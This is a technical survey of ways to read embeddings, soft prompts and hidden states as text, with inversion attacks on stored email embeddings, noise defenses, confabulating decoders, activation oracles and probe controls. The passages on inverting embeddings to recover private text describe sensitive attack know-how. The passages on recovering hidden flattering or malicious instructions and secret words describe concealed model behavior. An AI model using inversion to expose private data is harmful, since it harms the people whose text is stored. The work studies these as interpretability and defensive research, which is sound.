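GPT-4 judged leakage by reading the opening of each email and its reconstruction, then answering whether the reconstruction leaked "any information" about the original. The leakage score is the percentage of emails for which it answered yes, so one correct name or topic can be enough. The embedding model with the highest leakage, 92 percent, also had the lowest word overlap, 22 out of 100. In one example, the original mentions St. Lucie County, printing, and excitement that a picture is making money. The reconstruction includes all of these, but it also opens with "Congratulations", which is not in the original. An attacker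 would learn something real from this reconstruction, but someone using it to find out what the vector contains would also get an invented detail, which the leakage score doesn't penalize.

Newer methods reduce the requirements further. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which uses a small number of leaked vectors to learn a linear map from the unknown embedding space to a familiar one, and Zero2Text, which needs no leaked pairs. But all the reconstruction methods the paper surveys need either access to the embedding model or some pairs of texts and embeddings.

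### Noise and rounding

Morris and colleagues tested whether random noise protects embeddings from being turned back into text. They added a random number with a typical size of 0.01 to each coordinate of the GTR-base embeddings. Search quality fell by about 2 percent, while the BLEU score of the reconstructions fell by 87 percent. Seputis and colleagues confirmed the pattern.

GTR-base produces vectors of length 1 with 768 coordinates, so this noise has a length of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 0.28$. The noisy vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the original. A change that small barely affects which documents are nearest, but it can hide the details that distinguish one sentence from a similar one.

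Rounding has a similar effect. When Seputis and colleagues stored each coordinate in 8 bits, search quality on a set of nutrition documents barely changed, but BLEU fell from 63.1 to 20.7. So if an inverter returns vague or incorrect text for a stored embedding, compression may have removed information that the original vector contained.

Neither result shows that noise destroys the information, because the vec2text models had trained only on clean embeddings. ZSinvert did about as well with noise of 0.01 as with almost none, perhaps because it recovers less fine detail. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) uses only noisy embeddings to train a model that removes the noise before inversion, and reports promising reconstructions.

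### A wrong birthday at 0.99

Morris and colleagues print a table of successive guesses for a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass. It lists the facts in each guess and how similar the guess's embedding is to the original vector.

| Text | Date of birth | Place of birth | Occupation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | Painter and glass artist | |
| First guess | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | Artist | 0.85 |
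| Second guess | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | Painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| Third guess | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | Painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| Fourth guess | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | Painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The second guess scores 0.99 even though it has the wrong day and the wrong town. The third, whose only error is a missing comma, also scores 0.99. A user who accepted any guess above 0.95 would have stopped one round too early, with a fluent, specific sentence that was false.

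For vectors of length 1, the difference between two embeddings has length $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos}$. At a cosine of 0.99, this is 0.14, about a seventh of the length of either vector. The corrector receives the whole difference vector and could still use it to fix the date, but someone who sees only the rounded cosine can't tell that anything is left to fix.

A small example shows how a false text can even beat a true one. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for the topic, one for the wording and one for a number in the text, and that the topic dominates:

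| Text | Embedding | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 0, 1) | 1.00 |
| Same wording, wrong number | (10, 0, −1) | **0.98** |
| Different wording, right number | (10, 3, 1) | 0.96 |

Real embedding models often behave this way with negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared a headline about polar bear DNA helping to fight obesity with a close paraphrase and with its negation. One model gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Cao then tested several models on a standard collection of sentence pairs. Even for pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, a sentence was closer to its paraphrase than to its negation only 77 percent of the time.

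Numbers are a weak point too. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15 percent of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. The right answer was closer to the question 54 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Embeddings can still contain numbers, since vec2text recovered the artist's full date of birth from one. But the test also requires the embedding to reflect that 20 is more than 15, which is harder than storing "20". The result suggests that similarity scores are a poor way to check a figure.

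ZSinvert's results are another reason not to rank reconstructions by similarity alone. For GTR-base, its final correction step raised word overlap with the original text from 32 to 54 but lowered cosine similarity from 0.94 to 0.87. The same happened with all four embedding models. The search before that step selects directly for similarity, so it can find texts that score well but contain relatively few of the right words.

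Re-embedding can be more useful when a user changes one detail at a time. For the second guess about Gass, a user could embed a version with each of the 31 days in August and see which comes closest to the original vector. This works best when the rest of the text is already right, because other errors can make a wrong date come closest. A similarity of exactly 1 is strong evidence that the whole text is right. Earlier researchers had built unrelated texts with similar embeddings, but Morris and colleagues saw no sign of such collisions in their reconstructions.

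### Fluent decoders and invented details

Better language models make these errors harder to notice. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to read embeddings of clinical-trial abstracts. A small network converts each embedding into a vector that the model can process alongside ordinary words. The model writes the abstract in one pass, without comparing the embedding of what it wrote to the target. They also trained a version of vec2text on the same material, but it inverted each section of an abstract separately.

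ctELM and vec2text had fairly close re-embedding similarity scores, at 0.86 and 0.82. A language model grader rated ctELM's fluency at 0.92 out of 1 and vec2text's at 0.29. Their scores for agreement with the original trial were 0.34 and 0.26. So ctELM was somewhat more accurate, but its main advantage was fluency.

Vec2text produced phrases such as "resected apnea", which a reader would recognize as mistakes. ctELM's mistakes look like ordinary facts. It changed the number of patients from 463 to 1,000 and replaced the drug tropisetron with granisetron, a related drug for nausea. A reader without the original abstract would have no reason to question either change.

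### Vectors that no text produced

People also want to read vectors that don't come from any one text, such as an average of several documents' embeddings used as a summary, an embedding moved in some direction, or a query vector optimized by gradient descent to retrieve certain documents. An inverter returns text for all of these vectors.

Ondov and colleagues generated abstracts by averaging the embeddings of two randomly chosen trial abstracts and decoding the result. They paired each generated abstract with a real one and asked two medically trained members of their own team which was real. The experts chose the generated abstract in 44 percent of 50 pairs, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. This tests only plausibility, because a decoder that ignored the vector and made up a realistic trial could do just as well.

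The generated abstracts for averages had a mean similarity of 0.82 with the vectors they were meant to describe, which sounds better than it is. If two embeddings of length 1 have cosine $c$ with each other, their average has the following cosine with each of them:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + c}{2}}$$

At $c = 0.6$, this is 0.89. Copying either source abstract would score above 0.82 whenever $c$ is above about 0.35, which is probably common for two abstracts about clinical trials. The score therefore gives little reason to think the new text describes the midpoint better than either source does.

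One published example averages the embeddings of two trials, one comparing the effects of two opioids on the bladder and the other comparing two ways to manage indigestion. From this average, ctELM generated the finding that patients with constipation did better on injected diamorphine than on another injected drug. The topics are loosely related to the sources, but the finding is invented. Ondov and colleagues present such outputs as possible ideas for new studies, which is reasonable, but it would be badly misleading to treat this one as a description of what the two trials have in common.

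Their other experiment is better evidence that the decoder responds to the vector. They trained a linear classifier to separate embeddings of trials on men from those of trials on women, and used it to find a direction for the participants' sex. Adding this direction to an embedding changed the participants' sex in the generated abstract, and the change was complete at a strength of about 1. A direction for age also worked, and sometimes produced participants of intermediate age. The researchers predicted a particular change before they decoded anything, so a fluent but unrelated abstract would have counted as a failure. The experiment supports the parts of the text about sex and age, but doesn't test the parts about drugs and results.

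In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) used SONAR, a model that can decode its embeddings back into sentences. They averaged the embeddings of paired passages, one a more intense version of the other, and the averages decoded into coherent sentences of intermediate intensity. They checked this informally on a few examples, and the test was easy because the passages in each pair described much the same thing.

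There seems to be no published test of this kind on optimized query vectors. They are likely to be harder to invert than averages, because an optimized vector can be unlike anything the inverter was trained on, just as it can be for a tuned lens. With vec2text, one can measure how close the decoded text's embedding comes to the vector. A low similarity could mean that the search failed or that no text has an embedding nearby. Inverting embeddings of known texts of similar length with the same settings can help tell which. If those reach a similarity of 0.99 and the optimized vector never gets above 0.80, there is probably no close text to find.

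Even at a similarity of 0.95, the embedding of the decoded text would differ from the optimized vector by almost a third of the vector's length, and the useful part of the optimization may lie in that difference. A query vector is used to retrieve documents, so the natural check is to search with the decoded text and see whether it retrieves the same ones.

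## Asking a model to describe the vector

Nearest-token decoding and the lenses are applied to one vector at a time, but a model usually combines several. Suppose a soft prompt consists of the vectors $(1, 5)$ and $(1, -5)$, and a positive first coordinate makes the model answer in German. The tokens nearest to each vector will mostly reflect its large second coordinate, so they might have nothing to do with German. If attention at a later position averages the two vectors, the second coordinates cancel, leaving $(1, 0)$, and the model answers in German.

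One way around this is to give the vectors to a language model and ask what they mean. The model combines them much as it does in normal use, and its description can be as long as necessary. But a language model will usually write a fluent description even if it got no information from the vectors.

### Patching a soft prompt into a question

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, introduced InSPEcT, which works without training a new model:

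1. Run the model on the soft prompt and record the hidden states at some layer.
2. Write a second prompt with worked examples, each of which describes a classification task and lists its possible answers. End it with one placeholder token for each vector in the soft prompt.
3. Run the model on the second prompt and, at a layer that may differ from the first, replace the placeholders' hidden states with the recorded ones.
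4. Let the model continue the text.

If the model treats the soft prompt as a task, it should follow the pattern of the examples and describe that task. For a soft prompt that sorts news, one description was "Identify the topic of this article: technology, business, sports, world".

Ramati and colleagues tested this on two Llama chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The best descriptions named every possible answer. Descriptions improved as the soft prompts became more accurate during training, and they were also better for longer prompts. The worked examples didn't improve during training, so they can't explain the trend. This is good evidence that the descriptions depend on the vectors.

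The researchers also looked for unwanted shortcuts. They trained ten soft prompts on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in SNLI occur unusually often with one answer, so a model can guess that answer from the word alone. When the researchers asked which features the task used, the descriptions included such words more often for trained prompts than for untrained ones. The model's predictions tended to lean toward a word's associated answer when the description contained that word, but showed no lean on average when it didn't. Ramati and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether changing a description and converting it back into a soft prompt would change the predictions.

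Choosing the two layers is difficult in practice. A model with 32 layers has 1,024 possible pairs, and *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* reports that most of them produce nonsense. Searching all the pairs took about 25 minutes per task on a data-center GPU. The search also relied on the correct description to pick the pair with the best-matching output, and someone reading a stranger's soft prompt doesn't have that description.

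That person might instead pick the output that looks best, but with so many attempts, a good-looking one can turn up by luck. If one pair in a thousand produced a convincing but baseless description, a search over 1,024 pairs would find at least one about 64 percent of the time. Reusing a pair that worked on other tasks isn't safe either. In a test on new classification tasks, a pair chosen this way recovered none of the correct labels. The model described a prompt about musical instruments as a task of telling Shakespeare from Marlowe, which looks like an imitation of the worked examples.

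### Asking what a new word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a single new embedding for an invented word and left the rest of the model, Gemma 3 4B, unchanged. They added a sentence such as "Give me a ___ answer" to 700 questions, with the new word in the gap. The training answers all shared a property, such as being one sentence long or being wrong. They then asked the model what the word meant.

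When asked about the word trained on wrong answers, the model wrote that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". Training had included no description of this property. A stronger model also summarized the answers to twelve such questions, and using the summaries in place of the new word produced most of its effect.

Asking for synonyms worked less well. The table shows some of the results, along with the existing word whose embedding was the starting point.

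| Property of the training answers | Starting word | Synonyms the model gave |
|---|---|---|
| Long | "accurate" | "detailed", "extensive", "lengthy", "prolific" |
| Short | "accurate" | "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" |
| Refusing to help | "single" | "ineffective", "unproductive", "inefficient", "nonfunctional" |
| Flattering | "single" | "unmatched", "unrivaled", "uncommon", "unique" |
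| Using the word "like" a lot | "single" | "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" |

The synonyms given for the vectors trained to produce long answers and refusals fit that training. For the vectors trained to produce short answers and the use of "like", they are mostly synonyms of the starting word, and the same could be true for flattery. As with nearest tokens, asking the same question about each vector before training would help separate the effect of training from that of the starting word.

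Hewitt and colleagues use *machine-only synonyms* to mean words that people see as unrelated but that affect models similarly. One of their examples is "unrivaled", which made answers more flattering. This synonym may have a fairly ordinary origin, since "unrivaled" is close to both "single" and praise.

Another example, "lack", is harder to explain. The model offered it as a synonym for a word trained on one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The wording of the request can't fully explain the effect, because "record", another suggested synonym, didn't shorten Gemma's answers. A reader who judged the synonyms by plausibility would probably have rejected "lack".

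### Training the prompt inside a sentence

The trained word in these experiments was always inside a sentence, which may be why the model could describe it. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* tested this idea on the conciseness prompt described earlier. At first, the prompt was in its usual place, before the user's message. When asked what the prompt meant, the model gave answers such as "Rewrite." One answer mentioned conciseness, but as part of a request to summarize the instruction.

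The experimenters then trained a new prompt inside frames such as "Be ___", "Act ___" and "You should ___", switching between them so the prompt couldn't depend on one wording. This version imitated the written instruction about as well as the first, and the model now described it as "Be concise." or something equivalent.

A prompt for answering in Spanish showed a different problem. Without a frame, every description of it came out in Spanish. The prompt was still controlling the language of the output, so even a wrong description would have been in Spanish. With a frame, the model wrote "Please respond in Spanish."

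A leak is easy to notice when the language changes, but others are subtler. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that one affected their word for answers full of "like". The model probably used "like" a lot when answering questions about the word, and the stronger model summarizing those answers may have noticed. The summary would then be correct only because the stronger model had observed the behavior, which it could have done equally well from any other output.

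The frame may help because it gives the vectors a familiar grammatical role, such as that of an adjective after "be". The model's internal features partly support this. The written instruction to be concise activated 532 features of a sparse autoencoder. The unframed prompt activated 5 of these and the framed prompt 36, including features for brevity and short answers. But 36 is only 7 percent of the 532, so the framed prompt works quite differently from the written instruction in other respects.

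These results come from three behaviors and one small model. Framing also has to happen during training, so it can't make someone else's finished prompt readable.

The third behavior came from a steering vector, rather than a written instruction, that made the model write like a brooding literary narrator. The descriptions of the framed prompt included "Emulate J.G. Ballard." and an instruction to speak for "Iaeb Jagthos", who doesn't exist. The second answer alone might lead a reader to think this author is real. Several answers together suggest only that the prompt makes the model take on a character with a distinctive style. Framing also made the prompt less effective here, closing 66 percent of the gap to the steered model's behavior, compared with 76 percent for the unframed prompt.

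### A translator for soft prompts

Another option is to train a model specifically to describe soft prompts. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* did this with a copy of Llama-3.1-8B. Training required many soft prompts with known purposes, so the researchers generated 5,500 classification tasks. Each task had five related labels, such as "star", "comet", "galaxy", "planet" and "nebula", with 100 sentences per label. They trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors for each task, then trained the Llama copy to produce the task's labels from those vectors.

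On tasks held out from training, the translator found 80 percent of the correct labels on average. It also added wrong ones, which lowered its F1 score to 0.68. These figures imply that roughly four in ten of its labels were wrong. For the prompt about musical instruments, it listed all five correct labels ("drum", "piano", "violin", "flute" and "guitar") and then "harp", "cello" and "banjo", with nothing to separate the wrong labels from the correct ones.

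Some of the correct labels may be guesses as well. After producing "piano" and "violin", a language model could easily come up with "guitar" without any information from the soft prompt. One could measure this by giving an ordinary model the first two correct labels and counting how many of the others it guesses.

A second translator learned to write full instructions for a wider range of tasks, such as summarizing and generating questions. When used as prompts, these instructions kept an average of 32 percent of the soft prompts' performance. So the text is often relevant to the task but leaves out much of what makes the soft prompt work.

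A more basic problem is that the translator learns to describe the task a prompt was meant to do, even if the prompt does something else. Suppose a soft prompt trained on BoolQ makes the model answer "yes" every time. The translator would still learn from the prompt's training pair to describe it as answering questions about a passage. The researchers acknowledge that their task descriptions only approximate what the prompts have learned.

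They also found that the translator seemed to depend less than InSPEcT on how well a soft prompt works. This helps with identifying the intended task, but not with checking whether the prompt does it. Given the dishonest résumé prompt imagined earlier, such a translator might well describe it as ranking résumés fairly.

### Recovering a hidden instruction from lists of numbers

A proper test of self-description needs a vector whose correct description is known but hard to guess. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) uses subliminal learning to build such a test. If a model is told to love owls and then writes lists of numbers, a second model trained on those lists can also come to prefer owls, even though the lists contain nothing recognizable about owls.

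Their method, SALVE, tries to recover the original instruction from the numbers:

1. Give Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a system prompt that tells it to love a certain animal, have it continue number sequences, and keep 10,000 correctly formatted replies.
2. Put 128 random vectors in place of the system prompt and train them to make those replies as likely as possible, with the model frozen.
3. Leave the trained vectors in place and ask the model to repeat its system prompt. Use four different wordings and write the first few words of the reply for it.
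4. Sample 64 opening sentences this way. Try each as a written system prompt, and keep the four that make a sample of 256 number replies most likely.
5. Sample 16 continuations of each of these four and score them in the same way. Repeat for up to twelve rounds in all, then return the best text found in any round.

The search is there because, instead of describing the vector, the model often gave a generic system prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", or repeated the user's request.

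The researchers also show why the numbers could in principle be enough. Let $s^*$ be the hidden instruction and $s$ any other system prompt. With unlimited data, the average error under $s$ is

$$\text{loss}(s) = \text{constant} + d(s^* \,\|\, s)$$

where $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to compare evil twins with the original prompts. By an extension of the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, it is almost surely zero only for the hidden instruction itself. In practice the data are limited and filtered, and nobody can search every possible text, so this is a reason to try rather than a guarantee.

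The researchers ran each method five times for each of four animals. For comparison, they also used an instruction that is visible in the data, to write only numbers made of the digits 6 and 7.

| Method | How it looks for text | Named the hidden animal | Named the visible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALVE | Has the model describe a soft prompt, and searches over sentences | 18 of 20 | 5 of 5 |
| LARGO | Has the model describe a soft prompt, trains again from the description, and repeats | 17 of 20 | 5 of 5 |
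| OPRO | Has another language model read examples and suggest prompts | 0 of 20 | 5 of 5 |
| GCG | Swaps tokens with the help of gradients | 0 of 20 | 4 of 5 |
| PGD | Optimizes vectors while pulling them toward real tokens | 0 of 20 | 2 of 5 |
| Four other token-based methods | Variations on the last two approaches | 0 of 20 each | 0 or 1 of 5 each |

Most of the other methods could find an instruction when it was visible in the numbers, so faulty code alone doesn't explain their failure on the animals. Several found text that predicted the animal data better than an ordinary system prompt did, but the text was gibberish. SALVE's texts predicted the data even better and changed the model's stated favorite animal.

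The best of an equal number of separate descriptions, produced without the search, also named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. For these instructions, most of the success therefore came from asking the model about the trained vectors rather than from the search.

The descriptions are less reliable in their details. SALVE's best text for the cat data mentioned a "knowledgeable" assistant, although the original instruction was only about loving cats. LARGO's best text for the *owl* data praised "the beauty and elegance of cats", which correctly identified love for an animal but named the wrong one. LARGO mentioned owls in only two of its five runs on that data.

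Hu and colleagues also applied SALVE to ordinary-looking pairs of better and worse answers, selected so that training on them would make a model flattering or malicious. One recovered text included the line "I will only compliment you", followed by an admission of being judgmental about carbs. Another described a being with a garbled name that existed only to spread misery. When the researchers selected the pairs at random instead, SALVE almost always returned generic prompts. The method doesn't seem to produce sinister text by default, which makes the description of the malicious being more credible.

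A generic description is harder to interpret. It can mean that the vectors contain no unusual instruction, but the model also gave generic answers when there was an animal to find.

### When the describer answers from its own knowledge

In the animal experiment, the describing model couldn't guess the answer from the numbers, but tests on hidden states often do allow such guesses. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines two methods. Patchscopes, the framework behind InSPEcT, patches a hidden state into a model without further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about hidden states.

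Earlier work evaluated these methods with factual questions, such as what a country's currency is. On six sets of such questions, LIT averaged 64 percent with Llama 3.1 8B, and Patchscopes averaged 38 percent. The same model also scored 64 percent when given only the original text, with no hidden states. With Ministral 8B, the text alone gave 68 percent and LIT 61 percent. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a method extracted anything from the hidden states beyond what the model could get from the text.

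The describer could also be recovering the text from the states before answering. To see whether this was possible, the researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct the text, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This worked about as well as LIT on most sets of questions.

The researchers next needed facts that the described model had learned but the describer hadn't, so they trained a model on biographies of invented people. In one version, people's countries and tastes matched what their names suggested, and LIT named the right country 72 percent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3 percent, so LIT had apparently been inferring the countries from the names. With made-up names and attributes, both methods scored zero on every question.

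The zero is less conclusive than it looks, because the facts may have been hard to extract from the states with any method. In a later version with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe answered only 18 to 38 percent correctly.

The reverse experiment is more telling because the describer had learned about the invented people and the described model had not, so a faithful describer should have found nothing. LIT still answered 12 to 45 percent of questions correctly, depending on the attribute. It averaged 27 percent over the six attributes, compared with 24 percent when both models had learned the facts, so whether the described model had learned them made no visible difference to accuracy.

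A soft prompt usually has no original text to recover, so the describing model can't be guessing at that text. But it has learned what prompts usually say, and from that alone it could describe a list of sentiment labels or a helpful assistant, just as easily as it could guess a country from a name.

### Larger models trained to describe hidden states

Models trained on more varied questions about hidden states are called activation oracles. Anthropic reports that they generalize far beyond their training, for example by revealing a secret word that another model had learned to hint at but never say. Others have found them less dependable on safety-related tasks. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that many answers were too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles confidently made things up when pressed for specifics. Many of their apparent successes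 could have come from paraphrasing nearby text.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) improved the training, mainly by asking the oracles what a model would write next when this was hard to tell from the text so far. The new oracles gave more specific answers and invented fewer details, though they still often made things up.

Asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree can help. In Bauer and colleagues' test with secret words, 46.6 percent of single answers were right. Among cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3 percent were right, but fewer than one case in five met that standard. Checking for agreement can't filter out a stock answer that the describer gives every time, such as the helpful assistant.

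*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) found that an oracle's written confidence is almost no guide to whether it is right. If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is also only weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that developed blind spots for particular concepts after further training, and points out that a hidden state can contain a concept the oracle can't put into words.

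*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need questions with known answers. One model describes a hidden state in words, and a second model turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards both for making that vector match the original. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the hidden states.

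In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the hidden state at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the word. The researchers replaced the rabbit and related words in the description with a mouse and words to match, then turned both versions into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to the hidden state made the model switch to rhymes such as "mouse" and "house" about half the time. So the rabbit in the description was connected to the model's plan. But the same descriptions quoted lines that weren't in the text. The researchers advise relying more on general themes, and on claims that recur at several positions, than on specific details.

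Invented details are very common. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four of these describers that Anthropic released. Depending on the describer, the source text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 percent of the claims. Not all of these are false, because a correct claim about what the model plans to write next could count as unsupported. Another model could still use the descriptions to answer questions about the text with 79 to 86 percent accuracy.

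In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description called the singer Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but they convey that the text is about someone's real name, and two resemble "Grizzell". Training rewards any words that help the second model rebuild the vector, whether or not they are true. When Lek and colleagues trained three describers, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

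Training can also fail to reward a true statement. Suppose a vector is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the description correctly says "horizontal". That rules out half the possibilities, but the average of left and right is still zero, so the second model can't make a better single guess than it could without the description. Lek and colleagues therefore replaced the single guess with a model of all the vectors that fit a description. The descriptions remained useful, and unsupported claims increased less during training.

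Like the tuned lens and the text inverters, these describers were trained on vectors computed from real text, so given a steering vector or an optimized vector, they may produce a confident-sounding description of a document that never existed.

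## How to test a readout

To test a readout, one has to turn its words into a claim that could prove false. "Something about brevity" is too vague to test, but "With this vector in the input, the model answers most questions in under three sentences" can be checked by counting sentences. It is best to write the claim down before running the test, so that nobody adjusts it to fit the results.

The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most work. The early ones need only the readout and a few extra vectors, and they eliminate many readouts.

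### Repeat the reading under other conditions

The words can vary because of the readout or because of the vector. To test the readout separately, one can keep the vector fixed and rerun the readout with other random seeds, another measure of closeness and neighboring layers. The next test is to retrain the vector from different starting values and read the new version. If the retrained vector produces the same behavior but different words, the words probably reflect chance differences in training.

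LARGO's readings of the owl data, described in the previous section, would have looked unreliable on this test, since only two of five runs mentioned owls. The Jacobian lens did better. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the lens's qualitative results held up when the researchers counted only effects on the current position, kept attention fixed or averaged over a different number of texts.

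A readout can be stable and still be wrong, as when the same musical symbol was nearest to all 40 of the arithmetic vectors described earlier. Stability is therefore only weak evidence that a readout is right, though instability is a good reason to distrust it.

Trying many conditions also raises the chance that some output will look right by luck. Following earlier practice, Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes by inserting each hidden state at every layer of the describing model, and counted the result as correct if any output contained the answer. In a 32-layer model, a guess that is right 1 percent of the time would succeed at least once in about 28 percent of cases if the tries were independent. When the researchers shuffled the attributes of their invented people, Patchscopes still named the right board game 27 percent of the time, while LIT, which had one try, did so 1 percent of the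 time. They attribute such successes to lucky guesses among a small number of possible answers. Anyone who tries several layers should report the results for all of them, or choose the layer on one set of vectors and test it on another.

### Compare with vectors that should give nothing

The comparisons recommended earlier for nearest-token lists work for any readout. They involve running the readout on the untrained vector, on vectors trained for unrelated tasks, and on random vectors. The random vectors should have the same length as the vector under test, because a longer vector can have larger scores and effects regardless of its direction. A list of the model's most frequent tokens also helps to spot filler words.

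To make the comparison fair, one can choose a score in advance, such as the number of words about brevity among the top 20, and compute it for the real vector and for $N$ random ones. If $r$ of the random vectors score at least as high, the probability of doing this well by chance is about

$$\frac{r + 1}{N + 1}$$

If two of 99 random vectors match or beat the real one, the p-value is (2 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 3 percent. If a person judges the words, they shouldn't know which list came from which vector.

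These comparisons can expose wrong words, but they can't show that the remaining words are right. A vector's word list may differ from the list for every random vector and still misdescribe what the vector does.

### Control tasks for readouts that learn

Probes, trained translators and activation oracles learn from examples, so they can score well by using what they learned in training instead of what the vector contains. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this for probes. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. For comparison they built a *control task*, which works as follows:

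1. Give every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random.
2. Use that label wherever the word occurs, so that "dog" might count as a verb in every sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels.

Knowledge of grammar doesn't help a probe predict the control task's random labels, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

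| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real labels. But the large network can memorize almost any labels, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Dropout, the most popular method for restraining probes, didn't reliably help.

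Comparing probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse a conclusion. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which a probe can use for both the real task and the control task.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for not resembling language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it one label everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that selectivity can also mislead. Its prompting-based probe scored 74 percent on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on real ones, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other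 experiments pointed the opposite way. A hidden state contains the word's identity, which determines the random label, so success on the control task comes partly from information in the vector. A selectivity score is therefore useful for comparing similar probes, but it doesn't measure how much of the answer came from the vector.

The control should also test for the shortcut one suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning would work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so position could not help tell them apart.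 All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, so they must have detected something besides position. The average margin was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

A control also revealed a problem with Nadaf's probes for object colors, described earlier, which ranked the right answer in their top ten more than 82 percent of the time.

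A simple control for a model that describes vectors in words is to give it the vector from one example and score its answer against a different example. Whatever it still gets right comes from general knowledge. Li and colleagues saw this kind of guessing in their shuffled data, where the describer's answers fit the original attributes better than the ones the described model had learned. They suggest testing describers on inputs that the describer and the described model answer differently. If the describer switches to the described model's answer when it receives that model's hidden states, it is probably reading them.

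### Put the words in the vector's place

The *plug-in test* replaces the vector with the decoded words and measures how much of the vector's effect the words reproduce. Patel and colleagues had already proposed three measures of how faithful decoded tokens are to a soft prompt, two of which require this replacement. In all three, smaller values mean the tokens are more faithful.

The *distance* measure averages the squared distance from each of the $L$ prompt vectors $p_i$ to the nearest token embedding:

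$$\Delta_{\text{distance}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \min_t D(E_t,\, p_i)^2$$

The *output* measure compares the logits $z$ that the model produces with the soft prompt to the logits $z'$ that it produces with the decoded tokens, over $T$ output positions and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

$$\Delta_{\text{output}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{s=1}^{T} \frac{1}{V} \sum_{j=1}^{V} (z_{s,j} - z'_{s,j})^2$$

The *performance* measure compares the two prompts' average errors on the task, or their accuracies:

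$$\Delta_{\text{performance}} = \big|\text{loss}(\text{soft prompt}) - \text{loss}(\text{decoded tokens})\big|$$

The distance measure doesn't involve running the model, so it can't detect vectors, such as wayward prompts, that are close to a token but act differently from it.

The average squared difference between logits can misrepresent how much the model's predictions change. Adding 1 to every logit gives a difference of 1 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If the logit of one token out of 100,000 changes by 10, the average squared difference is only 0.001, although this could change the model's answer. Comparing probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence avoids both problems. Whichever measure is used, the model should continue the same text in both runs, since scores for the fifth word are hard to compare if the first four differ.

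Two prompts can have the same performance score but give different answers. If both are right on 80 percent of yes/no questions, they may still disagree on as many as 40 percent of them. It is better to compare their answers one by one.

### How much of the gap the words close

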